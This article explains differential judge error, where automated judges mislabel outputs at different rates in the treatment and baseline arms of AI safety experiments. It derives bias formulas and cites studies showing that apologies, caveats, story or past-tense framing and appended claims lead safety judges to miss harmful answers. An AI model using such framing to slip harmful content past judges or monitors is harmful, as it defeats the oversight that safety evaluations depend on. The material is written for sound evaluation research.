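# Differential judge error between treatment and baseline arms in AI safety experiments

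## What does it mean for a judge to err more on one arm?

Differential judge error occurs when an automated judge mislabels outputs more often in one arm of an experiment (one of the conditions being compared) than in another. The name adapts a term from epidemiology, differential misclassification. This error matters in AI safety because much of the evidence about which safety methods work comes from comparing automated labels between two arms.

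In a typical experiment, researchers send the same prompts to a baseline model and to a treatment model, which has an added safety method such as extra training or a filter. The prompts are often adversarial, written to draw out dangerous instructions. This produces thousands of answers, more than the researchers have time to read, so a judge (another language model or a smaller classifier) labels each one harmful or harmless. The share of an arm's answers labelled harmful is its harmful rate, also called the attack success rate when the prompts are adversarial. The headline result is the treatment rate minus the baseline rate. If the judge flags 70 of 200 baseline answers and 25 of 200 treatment answers, the effect is 12.5% − 35%, or −22.5 percentage points. A negative effect means that the method made the model safer.

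*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes reporting the judge's raw rate as common practice and warns that some apparent advances in the literature may be products of judge error. The worry is fair, but judge errors do not necessarily invalidate a comparison, and much depends on how the errors are distributed between the treatment and baseline arms.

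### Truth against verdict

An audit counts a judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which usually come from careful human annotation. The audit treats these labels as the truth, even though annotators also make mistakes. When all 200 baseline answers have both a reference label and a verdict, they can be sorted into four cells. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) calls this layout a validation table and uses it to sort patients by whether they truly responded to a drug. The counts below are illustrative.

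| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict: harmful | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Judge's verdict: harmless | 16 | 114 | 130 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single column. The judge flagged 64 of the 80 truly harmful answers, so its sensitivity (Se) is 80%. The 16 it missed are false negatives. It passed 114 of the 120 harmless answers, so its specificity (Sp) is 95%, and the 6 it wrongly flagged are false positives. Precision comes from a row. Of the 70 answers the judge flagged, 64 were harmful, so its precision is 91%. The researchers want to estimate prevalence, the share of all answers that are truly harmful. The true prevalence is 80/200, or 40%, but the judge flagged 70/200, which gives an estimate of 35%.

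Youden's J combines sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) into one number, J = Se + Sp − 1. For this judge, J is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75. J is also the difference between the rates at which the judge flags harmful and harmless answers, here 80% and 5%. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that flags everything has a J of 0, because its sensitivity is 100% but its specificity is 0%, and its verdicts carry no information about which answers are harmful.

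### Equal errors and unequal errors

Cappelleri and Chambers define misclassification of the outcome as non-differential when sensitivity and specificity are each the same in the treatment and control arms. If either one differs between the arms, the misclassification is differential.

Both quantities condition on the truth. The definition asks how often the judge is wrong about the harmful answers in each arm and, separately, how often it is wrong about the harmless ones. How often it is wrong overall does not enter. This may sound pedantic, but a safety method that works changes the mix of answers, and overall accuracy depends on the mix:

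accuracy = Se × prevalence + Sp × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose the method works, and only 20 of the 200 treated answers are truly harmful. The next table compares the baseline arm with two possible treatment arms. The judge has the same error rates as on the baseline in one, and is much worse at spotting harm in the other.

| | Baseline | Treatment, same error rates | Treatment, lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
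| Truly harmful answers | 80 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Harmful answers caught | 64 | 16 | 7 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 35% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy | 89% | 93.5% | 89% |
| Precision | 91% | 64% | 44% |

The judge's error here is non-differential because its error rates on harmful and harmless answers are the same in both arms. Even so, from the baseline arm to the treatment arm, its accuracy rises by four and a half percentage points and its precision falls from 91% to 64%. Accuracy rises because the judge errs less often on harmless answers than on harmful ones, and the treatment arm has more harmless answers. Precision falls because the treatment arm has 9 false positives and only 16 true positives.

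When sensitivity is lower, the judge's accuracy matches the baseline exactly, even though it misses 13 of 20 harmful answers. Anyone who compared the two arms by accuracy would worry about the harmless case and accept the bad one, so agreement rates are a poor test for differential error.

### Where the idea comes from

Epidemiologists study misclassified exposures more than misclassified outcomes. For example, people who have fallen ill may try harder than healthy people to recall past exposures. In a safety experiment, the researchers know which arm each answer came from because they sent the prompt. Only the outcome label can be wrong, so the relevant medical literature is on misclassified outcomes.

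Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, calls measurement errors differential when they are related to which intervention a patient was assigned. A familiar cause is an assessor knowing which patients received the drug. If an X-ray is ambiguous, a doctor who believes in the drug may see healing in a treated patient but not in one on placebo. The doctor's beliefs can affect the measurement much less when the outcome is death.

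A judge can err more on one arm without anyone being partial. In one of the handbook's examples, a new drug causes severe headaches but no tumours. The headaches lead doctors to order more MRI scans, which turn up more symptomless brain tumours in the drug arm. In the terms of the two-by-two table, the treatment has raised sensitivity in one arm. *Information bias*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, has a similar case. Firefighters undergo more medical screening than the general population, so a study may find more prostate cancer among them whether or not the work causes it.

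The statistical problem goes back at least to 1954, when Irwin Bross published a paper in *Biometrics* on misclassification in two-by-two tables. One of his examples was a mental health survey too large for psychiatrists to diagnose every respondent. A questionnaire with a cut-off score classifies them instead, and it labels some healthy people as ill and some ill people as healthy. A language model that judges experiment outputs plays much the same role as the questionnaire.

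Whether the mistakes could be assumed equal across groups took longer to settle. In *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), Gullen, Bearman and Johnson explicitly assumed that the chance of a wrong disease label is the same in both groups. Under that assumption, classification errors would never make the difference between two samples look larger than it was. In *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias* (1975), Goldberg found that the error rates of real medical screening tests violated the usual assumptions, and that the gap in false positive rates between the groups caused much of the resulting bias.

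Textbooks now treat the distinction as standard. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, applies it to automated scoring of language models and credits the underlying algebra to Bross and a 1977 paper by Copeland and colleagues.

### Noise, bad judges and bad prompts

Differential error is easy to confuse with random noise. A judge may return different verdicts on the same answer between runs. If this lowers sensitivity and specificity equally in both arms, the error is non-differential. The counts also vary by chance. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% will catch 16 of 20 harmful answers on average, but it might catch 13 or 18 in a given experiment.

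A gap between arms in the judge's underlying error rates is a systematic error. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* explains that random error shrinks as a study grows, while systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large one. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, makes the same point about companies that test product changes with a language-model judge. If the judge's accuracy depends on the arm, running more tasks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

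A judge can also be poor without its error being differential. A judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70% has a J of 0.3, and few people would trust any single verdict from it. But if those figures hold in both arms, the error is non-differential, and the expected effect comes out too small but with the correct sign. *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* describes a medical counterpart. Some studies took COVID-19 admissions from hospital billing data, which included patients who came in for other reasons and happened to test positive. The data were a poor record of who was ill with COVID-19, but the problem was about the same for vaccinated and unvaccinated patients.

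A judge can also be accurate in both arms and still have differential error. This case gets less attention and is probably more dangerous. For example, a judge might catch 98% of harmful answers in one arm and 93% in the other, which is excellent by any ordinary standard.

A skewed set of prompts is a separate problem from judge error. If every prompt concerns chemistry, we would learn little about how the method handles requests for malware, even with a perfect judge. EFSA classifies this kind of fault as selection bias and mislabelling as information bias. The two can still interact, because a judge's sensitivity is an average over the kinds of harmful answer it grades. A gap between arms on chemistry prompts may therefore shrink, grow or vanish on other prompts.

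### A claim about a difference

Few safety papers rely much on the absolute rate of harm, because it depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose, and adversarial prompts are not a random sample of what users do. Readers mainly take away that the method cut harm, perhaps by half, relative to the model without it. To measure that difference, the judge's errors must be comparable across the two arms.

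Evidence that a judge is good in general does not show that it is equally accurate on both arms. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls model comparison more fragile than scoring a single model, because the assumptions used to correct the judge may not hold equally well for both models. The usual validation cannot reveal a difference between arms because it pools their outputs into one accuracy figure or F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity).

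Crayton's experiment shows that a judge with a good pooled score can still err much more in one condition than in another. Six language models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under six prompt conditions that differed in how they framed the question or pressed for an answer. An automatic scorer, which combined fixed rules with a language model, flagged answers that made unsupported claims about these invented subjects. In an audit of 288 answers, balanced across models and conditions, the scorer's pooled F1 was 0.916, but it wrongly flagged 1 of 38 clean answers in one condition and 7 of 21 in another.

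Those are small counts, and a formal test did not reject equal false positive rates across the six conditions (p = 0.11), so luck could account for much of the spread. The reference labels also came from another language model, not from people. A second audit is more persuasive because it examined the comparison itself. It took 300 pairings of a model with a question and scored the answers to each under every condition. One comparison was between a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge and one that merely asked it to reconsider. The confident wording raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the automatic scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. The scorer had therefore overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8).

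For another contrast in the same audit, between two more forceful follow-ups, the scorer's estimate was −16.3 points and the reference estimate was −16.7. The same scorer, on the same models and questions, was accurate enough for one comparison and badly off for another, and a researcher could not have used a pooled F1 to determine which comparison was accurate.

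## Which way does the estimated effect move?

Unequal judge error can make a safety method look better than it is, hide a real benefit, or make a beneficial method look harmful. Which of these happens depends on which of the judge's error rates differs between the arms and on how common harm is.

### Deriving the formula

Start with a single arm, and let p be the share of its answers that are truly harmful. The judge flags a share Se of the harmful answers and a share 1 − Sp of the harmless ones, so

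flagged rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p, and writing J for Se + Sp − 1, gives

flagged rate = (1 − Sp) + J × p

If no answers were harmful, the judge would still flag a share 1 − Sp of them. Each percentage-point increase in the true harm rate raises the flagged rate by only J percentage points.

Now let the subscript 0 stand for the baseline and 1 for the treatment, and let Δ mean treatment minus baseline, so that ΔSe = Se₁ − Se₀. The baseline's flagged rate is (1 − Sp₀) + J₀ × p₀. For the treatment arm, put Se₀ + ΔSe in place of Se and Sp₀ + ΔSp in place of Sp:

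treatment flagged rate = (1 − Sp₀) + J₀ × p₁ + ΔSe × p₁ − ΔSp × (1 − p₁)

Subtract the baseline rate. The 1 − Sp₀ cancels, which leaves

observed effect = J₀ × true effect + ΔSe × p₁ − ΔSp × (1 − p₁)

Schultzberg gives the formula in this form, where the first term is the true effect multiplied by the judge's J on the baseline. The other two terms are the differential error. They are zero when the judge's error rates are the same in both arms, but they can be large even when there is no true effect.

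In Schultzberg's example, a company tests a product change, so "positive" means that an output passes. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on the old version, which makes J₀ 0.85. The change raises the true pass rate by 2.0 points, to 65%, but the judge is three points less sensitive to the new version's outputs, a gap few people would notice unless they were looking for it. The true gain contributes 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.70 points, and the lost sensitivity contributes −3 × 0.65 = −1.95 points. The company therefore measures an effect of −0.25 points and may well discard a real improvement.

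The differential part can never exceed the larger of the two gaps, because the weights p₁ and 1 − p₁ add up to one. If neither error rate differs by more than three points between the arms, differential error moves the estimate by at most three points. An error of that size would be larger than a true effect of two points, but would matter little for an effect of forty. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which studies a fixed judge scoring successive versions of an AI agent, splits the error in the same way and also concludes that the differential part dominates when two versions differ little.

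### A worked example

Suppose 40% of baseline answers and 30% of treatment answers are truly harmful, so the true effect is −10 points. On the baseline, the judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it flags 39% of the answers.

If the judge's error rates stay the same under treatment, it flags 30.5% of the treatment answers, and the observed effect is −8.5 points. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) describes such a judge as a linear filter that scales the difference between two models by J. Crayton accounts for the 1.5-point shortfall from the true effect by netting false positives against false negatives in each arm. In every hundred baseline answers, the judge misses 4 harmful ones and wrongly flags 3 harmless ones, so it undercounts harm by 1. In every hundred treatment answers, it misses 3 and wrongly flags 3.5, so it overcounts by 0.5. The gap between the arms narrows because the treatment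 arm has fewer harmful answers to miss and more harmless ones to wrongly flag.

If sensitivity falls to 75% under treatment, the judge flags only 26% of the treatment answers and the observed effect is −13 points, so the method looks almost a third more effective than it is. With the same drop in sensitivity, a method that only made harmful answers harder to recognise would also appear to work. If 40% of answers were harmful in both arms, the judge would flag 33% of the treatment answers, and the experiment would show an effect of −6 points although the true effect is zero.

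If sensitivity returns to 90% and specificity falls to 80% instead, the judge flags 41% of the treatment answers and the observed effect is +2 points. The method appears to have increased harm slightly, when it actually reduced harm by a quarter.

The table below uses smaller changes, of five points each, to show every direction the estimate can move. The true effect is −10 points throughout, and a judge with equal error in both arms would give an estimate of −8.5.

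| Judge's error rates under treatment | Method looks | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls | Safer | −10.0 |
| Sensitivity rises | Less safe | −7.0 |
| Specificity falls | Less safe | −5.0 |
| Specificity rises | Safer | −12.0 |
| Sensitivity falls, specificity rises | Safer, from both changes | −13.5 |
| Sensitivity rises, specificity falls | Less safe, from both changes | −3.5 |
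| Both fall | Depends on p₁; here less safe | −6.5 |
| Both rise | Depends on p₁; here safer | −10.5 |

("Safer" and "less safe" are relative to the −8.5 points from equal error.)

The two error rates bias the estimated effect most when they move in opposite directions. A judge that becomes more lenient towards the treatment arm, for example, misses more harm and raises fewer false alarms, and both changes make the method look better. If both error rates rise instead, the bias is smaller because the errors partly cancel. With sensitivity at 75% and specificity at 80% under treatment, the observed effect is −2.5 points, which still has the correct sign.

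In the first row, a five-point fall in sensitivity happens to offset the shrinkage exactly, so the estimate is correct by accident. A correct estimate therefore doesn't prove that the judge's error is equal in both arms.

The estimated effect reverses sign only if the part due to differential error outweighs the shrunken true effect, which is 8.5 points here. Specificity would have to fall below about 83% under treatment. A change in sensitivity alone could not reverse the sign, because even raising it to 100% would add only 3 points.

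Crayton's audit of answers about invented films and cities provides a real case to compare with the table. One follow-up prompt insisted that the invented subject existed, and another neutrally asked the model to reconsider. In the smaller audit, the automatic scorer caught every unsupported claim under both prompts, but its specificity was 96% under the neutral prompt and 82% under the insistent one. By the formula, the scorer should therefore overstate how much the insistent prompt increased unsupported claims. On matched cases, it put the increase at 11.3 points, compared with 7.0 by the reference labels. This agreement with the formula is encouraging but not decisive, because the specificities rest on only 48 answers per prompt.

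### Accurate annotators, wrong effects

A more accurate judge does not always give a more accurate estimate of the effect. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows this with a simulated drug study. Three simulated annotators with different patterns of error read the same 10,000 patient records and marked whether each one mentioned an adverse event. About half the patients took the new drug, which truly raises the log-odds of an event by 1.0.

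| Annotator's errors | Overall accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events in the drug group, 1% in the comparison group | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events in the drug group, 30% in the comparison group | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the estimate closest to the true effect. Its error rates were the same in both groups, so they only shrank the estimated effect. The other two were almost equally accurate overall, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look much more dangerous. The directions of these shifts match the table above, although log-odds don't follow the formula exactly.

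Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight open language models, all well behind the best models of late 2026. One study was a randomised trial of a literacy programme, with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools. Human raters' scores of the pupils' essays showed an effect of 0.44 on social studies writing. The eight models' scores gave smaller effects, from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the human raters (a correlation of 0.73) gave a fairly modest effect, while a model with a correlation of 0.65 came closest to the human result, at 0.35.

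The trial doesn't establish that the models' error differed between the treated and untreated groups. All eight estimates were positive and smaller than the human one, a pattern that equal error could also produce, and Yang and Wang did not measure each model's error separately in the two groups.

The second reanalysis used reports from Russian state television to test whether the broadcaster linked Russian officials to good economic news more often than to bad. Crowdworkers' labels gave a difference of about 0.24 in the probability of a link, but labels from two of the eight models gave a difference of the opposite sign. Because the label is binary, a judge that beats chance and has the same error rates on good and bad news cannot, on average, reverse the difference. So those two models probably erred differently on good news and bad news, unless the crowdworkers did. Pairs of annotators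 disagreed on 29% to 66% of the news fragments, so it may be wrong to treat anyone's labels as the truth.

### When harm is rare

The formula weights a change in sensitivity by p₁ and a change in specificity by 1 − p₁. At a harmful rate of 50%, the two matter equally. Many safety methods push the harmful rate down to a few percent, where specificity matters far more.

When p₁ is 2%, there are 49 harmless answers for every harmful one, so a one-point change in specificity under treatment moves the observed effect 49 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity. A one-point fall in specificity raises the observed effect by 0.98 points, while a ten-point fall in sensitivity lowers it by 0.2 points.

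Suppose the method in this case halved the harm rate, from 4% to 2%. With equal error in both arms, the judge from the running example would give an effect of −1.7 points. If its specificity under treatment is 94% instead of 95%, the estimate is −0.72 points. At 93% it is +0.26, so the method appears to increase harm slightly. If the judge kept its 95% specificity but missed every harmful answer under treatment, the apparent benefit would roughly double, but this shift of 1.8 points is still smaller than the one caused by a two-point fall in specificity. Sensitivity matters more when harm is common. If an attack still succeeds 90% of the time under treatment, a one-point change in sensitivity shifts the estimate nine times as much as a one-point change in specificity.

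Medical researchers have found the same pattern in simulations. *Selection and Misclassification Biases in Longitudinal Studies* simulated diseases affecting 5% to 20% of a population and found that a test's specificity affected the bias in the estimates much more than its sensitivity did.

A Covid-19 vaccine simulation shows the direction of the error and how much specificity matters. In *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023) simulated studies that compare the odds of a positive test between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Each study had 10,000 people, and 20% of the unvaccinated were infected. The vaccine cut the odds of infection to a tenth or a fifth. They ran each of 16 combinations of test accuracy and vaccine effect 1,000 times, and measured bias as the estimated odds ratio divided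 by the true one. A value above 1 means the vaccine looked less effective than it was.

When the test had perfect specificity and was equally sensitive in both groups, the median bias was negligible, between 1.01 and 1.03. When the test caught 97.5% of infections among the vaccinated but 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the bias was 1.09. Swapping those two rates gave a bias of 0.96, which made the vaccine look slightly better than it was.

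Eusebi and colleagues then lowered specificity to 99% in both groups, and the bias ranged from 1.08 to 1.38. This biased the estimate more than a five-point gap in sensitivity did. When the vaccine cuts the odds of infection to a tenth, only about 2.4% of vaccinated people are infected, so a 1% false positive rate adds roughly two false cases for every five real ones.

### Exceptions to shrinkage

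Researchers often defend an imperfect measure by saying that its errors are the same in both groups, so the true effect must be at least as large as the estimate. The first term of the formula supports this, at least on average, but only when the effect is a difference in rates between two known arms, the label has two possible values, and the judge is better than chance.

The judge must do better than chance because a negative J reverses the sign of the estimated effect. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, simulated studies in which an exposure doubled the risk of disease. When they recorded the exposure with a sensitivity and specificity of 40% each, the average risk ratio was 0.93, as if the exposure were mildly protective.

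**Ratios.** Some papers report the treatment rate divided by the baseline rate instead of the difference. If specificity is perfect, so that the judge flags only harmful answers, and sensitivity is equal in both arms, each measured rate is the true rate multiplied by the sensitivity, which cancels in the ratio. Cappelleri and Chambers show this for a hypothetical trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of controls respond. As sensitivity falls, the ratio stays at 2, but the difference and the odds ratio shrink. With perfect sensitivity and 95% specificity, however, the ratio falls to 1.88.

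Non-differential error leaves relative risk unbiased only when specificity is perfect, though Eusebi and colleagues remark that it always does. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* has a counterexample with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both groups, as in the running example. True rates of 10% and 5% appear as 13.5% and 9.25%, so a risk ratio of 2 appears as 1.46. A safety method that halved harm from 10% to 5% would seem to have cut it by less than a third.

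When exposure has more than two levels, non-differential error can push the estimated effects for the middle levels away from zero or reverse their direction. It can even reverse the trend across all levels. Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990) give examples of each.

Errors in classifying outcomes can also reverse the sign of an estimated effect, even when the error rates are the same in both arms. Suppose a judge sorts answers into refusals, partly harmful answers and fully harmful answers, and its only error is to label 40% of the fully harmful answers in each arm as partly harmful. In the next table, the treatment raises the share of partly harmful answers by 5 percentage points, but the judge's labels show a fall of 5 points.

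| | True share, baseline | True share, treatment | Judge's share, baseline | Judge's share, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Partly harmful | 20% | 25% | 36% | 31% |
| Fully harmful | 40% | 15% | 24% | 9% |

Merging the classes into two does not reliably solve the problem. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) warn in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that collapsing a variable with several levels can easily turn non-differential error into differential error. For example, suppose the true shares are the same, partly and fully harmful answers both count as harmful, and a different judge misses 20% of the partly harmful answers and 2% of the fully harmful ones, again in both arms. Its sensitivity to harm is 92% on the baseline but about 87% under treatment, because partly harmful answers make up a larger share of the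 harmful answers under treatment.

**Prompts of unequal difficulty.** *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* notes that a judge can treat both arms identically on every task and still distort the comparison, if it is less accurate on the tasks that only the new version passes than on the tasks that only the old version passes. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, a safety method turns 20 harmful answers harmless and 10 harmless answers harmful. The true effect on the harmful-answer rate is −10 points. If the judge's J is 0.4 on the 20 prompts and 0.9 on the 10, the expected measured effect is −20 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.9 = +1 point. The bias formula still holds, but the judge's average sensitivity or specificity differs between the arms even though it treats them identically on every prompt.

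**Correlated errors.** The usual rule also assumes that errors in one variable are independent of errors in the others. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* calls errors correlated when they have a shared cause. This can't happen in a plain two-arm experiment, where only the outcome label can be wrong, but it can when one judge labels both variables. For example, a study might test whether models that voice suspicion of being tested behave more harmfully, using a single judge to label both suspicion and harm. Suppose each is truly present in 20% of answers and the two are unrelated, but 10% of answers are garbled and the judge flags all of those for both. The judge's errors then create a 29-point gap, with 49% of the answers labelled suspicious also labelled harmful, compared with 20% of the rest.

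**Nearly equal error.** Error rates are seldom exactly equal, which is perhaps the most practical exception. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which approximately non-differential error does not pull the estimate towards zero. Suppose the method in the running example cut harm from 40% to 38%. By the formula, equal error would shrink the effect by 0.3 points, from −2.0 to −1.7. A fall in sensitivity of just 0.8 points under treatment would cancel that shrinkage, and a larger fall would exaggerate the benefit. An audit would need thousands of harmful answers to detect such a gap, so a claim that an estimate is conservative often has little evidence behind it.

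### One experiment and the long-run average

Even when every condition for shrinkage holds, the rule describes only the average over many repetitions of a study. Jurek and colleagues simulated 10,000 studies of 10,000 people each, half of them with an exposure that raised their risk of disease from 1% to 1.5%. Exposure was recorded with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for both the sick and the healthy. The average estimated risk ratio was 1.28, as the rule predicts, but 19% of the studies overestimated the true ratio of 1.5, and 9% put it below 1.

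Whitcomb and Naimi distinguish bias, a tendency across repetitions, from error, the distance between one study's result and the truth. In one of their scenarios, with 95% sensitivity and perfect specificity, misclassification barely moved the average estimate, from 1.99 to 1.98, but in 46% of the 500 simulated studies it made the estimate larger than the one from correctly recorded data.

Safety experiments are often small enough for sampling noise to push the observed effect past the true one, even when judge error shrinks the effect on average. In the running example with equal error and 200 answers per arm, the observed effect averages −8.5 points, with a standard error of about 4.7 points. Around 38% of such experiments would show an effect stronger than the true −10, so a researcher with only one result cannot say that judge error made it too small.

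### Why more outputs don't help

A larger experiment removes this kind of luck. With 20,000 answers per arm, almost none of the experiments above would overstate the effect. Their estimates would cluster around −8.5 points, which has the correct sign but is the wrong size.

A larger sample helps less when judge error differs between arms. In the earlier example, the method does nothing, 40% of answers are harmful in both arms, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 75% under treatment. On average, the experiment shows an effect of −6 points at any sample size, and a larger sample only narrows the interval around that figure.

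| Answers per arm | Typical 95% interval for the effect | Chance of a statistically significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −15.4 to +3.4 | 24% |
| 2,000 | −9.0 to −3.0 | 98% |
| 20,000 | −6.9 to −5.1 | Nearly 100% |

The smallest experiment would usually be inconclusive, which is reasonable because the treatment has no real effect. The largest would nearly always produce a precise estimate of a benefit that does not exist. A confidence interval reflects only how much the flagged rates would vary if the researchers drew new answers and gave them to the same judge. The judge would misclassify the new answers in the same way, so the interval does not account for that error.

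Schultzberg reports a similar calculation for a product change with a true gain of 1.6 points and a judge three points less sensitive to the new version. With 1,000 tasks per arm, the observed effect has the wrong sign 58% of the time. The formula gives an average observed effect of about −0.5 points, so the wrong sign becomes nearly certain with more tasks.

The problem also appears in real data when a language model labels the groups rather than the outcome. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) examined a model that labelled LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs, which understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. Adding more postings could not remove this bias. The labels had passed a precision check, but precision does not account for the remote jobs that the model missed.

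## Why would a safety method change how often the judge is wrong?

A judge can err more on one arm without knowing which arm an answer came from, because safety methods change how answers read. A treated model may apologise more, add warnings, tell a story instead of listing steps, or break off into nonsense. If the judge's verdict depends on any of these features and one arm has more of them, the error rates will differ. Hiding the arm from the judge therefore does little about most of the causes below. *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes a similar point about adversarial testing in general, where each model has its own style and each attack distorts the outputs differently.

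### Apologies, caveats and tone

Models often apologise when they refuse, so an apology is usually a sign of a safe answer. A judge that relies on this correlation may pass a harmful answer because it opens with "I'm sorry". The judge then misses a larger share of harmful answers in the arm with more apologies, which is usually the treatment arm, so the method looks safer than it is.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language-model judges from five families. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts in five areas, such as misinformation and self-harm, and the researchers collected 2,303 pairs of model answers. In the first test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that differed only by an apology added at the front, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo, the most affected judge, picked the apologetic copy more often than the original, by up to 98 percentage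 points.

That figure exaggerates the practical danger, because the judge could base its choice only on the apology. In the second test, which was closer to a real comparison, the judges compared answers from two different models, and the researchers added an apology to every answer from one of them. The apologies changed that model's win rate by at most about 15 points, and by more than two points with nine of the 11 judges. One judge, Command R, marked the apologetic answers down in both tests, so it would make a method that added apologies look less safe than it is.

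These judges picked the safer of two answers, so the results can't be converted into sensitivity and specificity. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 answers with human labels, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Human annotators then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched at least 99% of the time. The rewriting had not changed whether the answers were harmful, so any change in the judges' error rates came from the new format or style.

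The table shows how turning the answers into stories affected four openly available safety judges. The last column applies the bias formula to a hypothetical method that turns every answer into a story and does nothing else, assuming 40% of answers are harmful in both arms.

| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original and story | Harmless answers flagged, original and story | Apparent effect (true effect 0) |
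|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12%, 36% | 22%, 14% | −14.4 points |
| ShieldGemma | 50%, 70% | 10%, 4% | −11.6 points |
| WildGuard | 2%, 12% | 12%, 6% | −7.6 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4%, 2% | 12%, 18% | +4.4 points |

For the first three judges, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, and both changes would make the imaginary method look safer. The largest rise in the miss rate, 0.24, came from 12 answers out of 50. Llama Guard 3's sensitivity rose and its specificity fell, but only by one harmful answer and three harmless ones, which could easily be chance. Style didn't always matter, since the bulleted lists changed no judge's miss rate by more than two percentage points.

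More recent evidence suggests that changes of tone now rarely alter many judges' verdicts. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added short passages before or after 600 model replies without changing the replies. Passages that changed only the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% of any other language-model judge's. If 30% of answers are harmful, a two-point fall in sensitivity shifts the estimated effect by 0.6 points, which few experiments would detect.

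Passages that also made a new claim about the reply caused more errors, at least for some judges. The most effective one flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Sometimes the added text helped. With a disclaimer attached, Claude caught ten harmful replies it had previously missed and still caught all the ones it had caught before. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only the harmful content, its flip rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%.

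A researcher who knows only that a method adds caveats can't tell how large the bias is, or even be sure of its direction, because both depend on the judge and its prompt.

### Harm inside a story or a history lesson

A harmful answer may come as dialogue in a story, or as an account of how people once did something. The answer still contains all the instructions, but a judge may treat the framing as a way of avoiding the request. It then misses the harm, so its sensitivity falls.

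Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, reports a severe case of this. Two models each answered the same 900 adversarial prompts, and eight language models graded every answer as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. On the answers from Gemma 3 12B, one grader, Llama 3.1 8B, never used the label "comply". It still agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the answers, but a grader that labelled every answer a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%, the share that the reference judge called refusals.

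The reference judge found 128 compliant answers in that set. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 96 of them as evasions and the other 32 as refusals. Of the 128 answers, 63 responded to requests phrased in the past tense and resembled historical overviews, and another 15 were fiction. A larger grader, gpt-oss-20b, labelled 11 of the 15 fictional answers as compliant. Small models could do better when the answers were more direct in form. Qwen3-8B correctly labelled only 95 of the 280 compliant answers across both sets, but it correctly labelled 21 of the 30 from one family of prompts without a fictional or historical frame.

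The reference judge is also a language model, so these counts measure disagreement with it, not error. Human volunteers labelled a sample of each set and found compliance in 27% and 28% of answers, where the reference judge had found 17% and 15%, so it may well have missed harm too. But the volunteers agreed with it less than half the time on the answers it called evasive, so the boundary between evasion and compliance is unclear even to people. Bin Safi did not test classifiers trained specifically for safety, or a plain harmful-or-harmless rubric, which would have no "evasive" label.

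A judge that misses some forms of harm more often than others would bias a comparison between arms if the safety method changed the form of the harm that remains. Both arms receive the same prompts, but different prompts may produce harmful answers in each. Suppose safety training stops the model from answering direct requests but leaves it just as willing to answer inside a story. Most harmful answers in the treatment arm would then be stories. A grader like Llama 3.1 8B would miss nearly all of them, so the method would appear to have eliminated harm.

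### Harmless answers that look harmful

Specificity falls when a method produces harmless answers that resemble harmful ones. The judge flags them, and the method looks less safe than it is.

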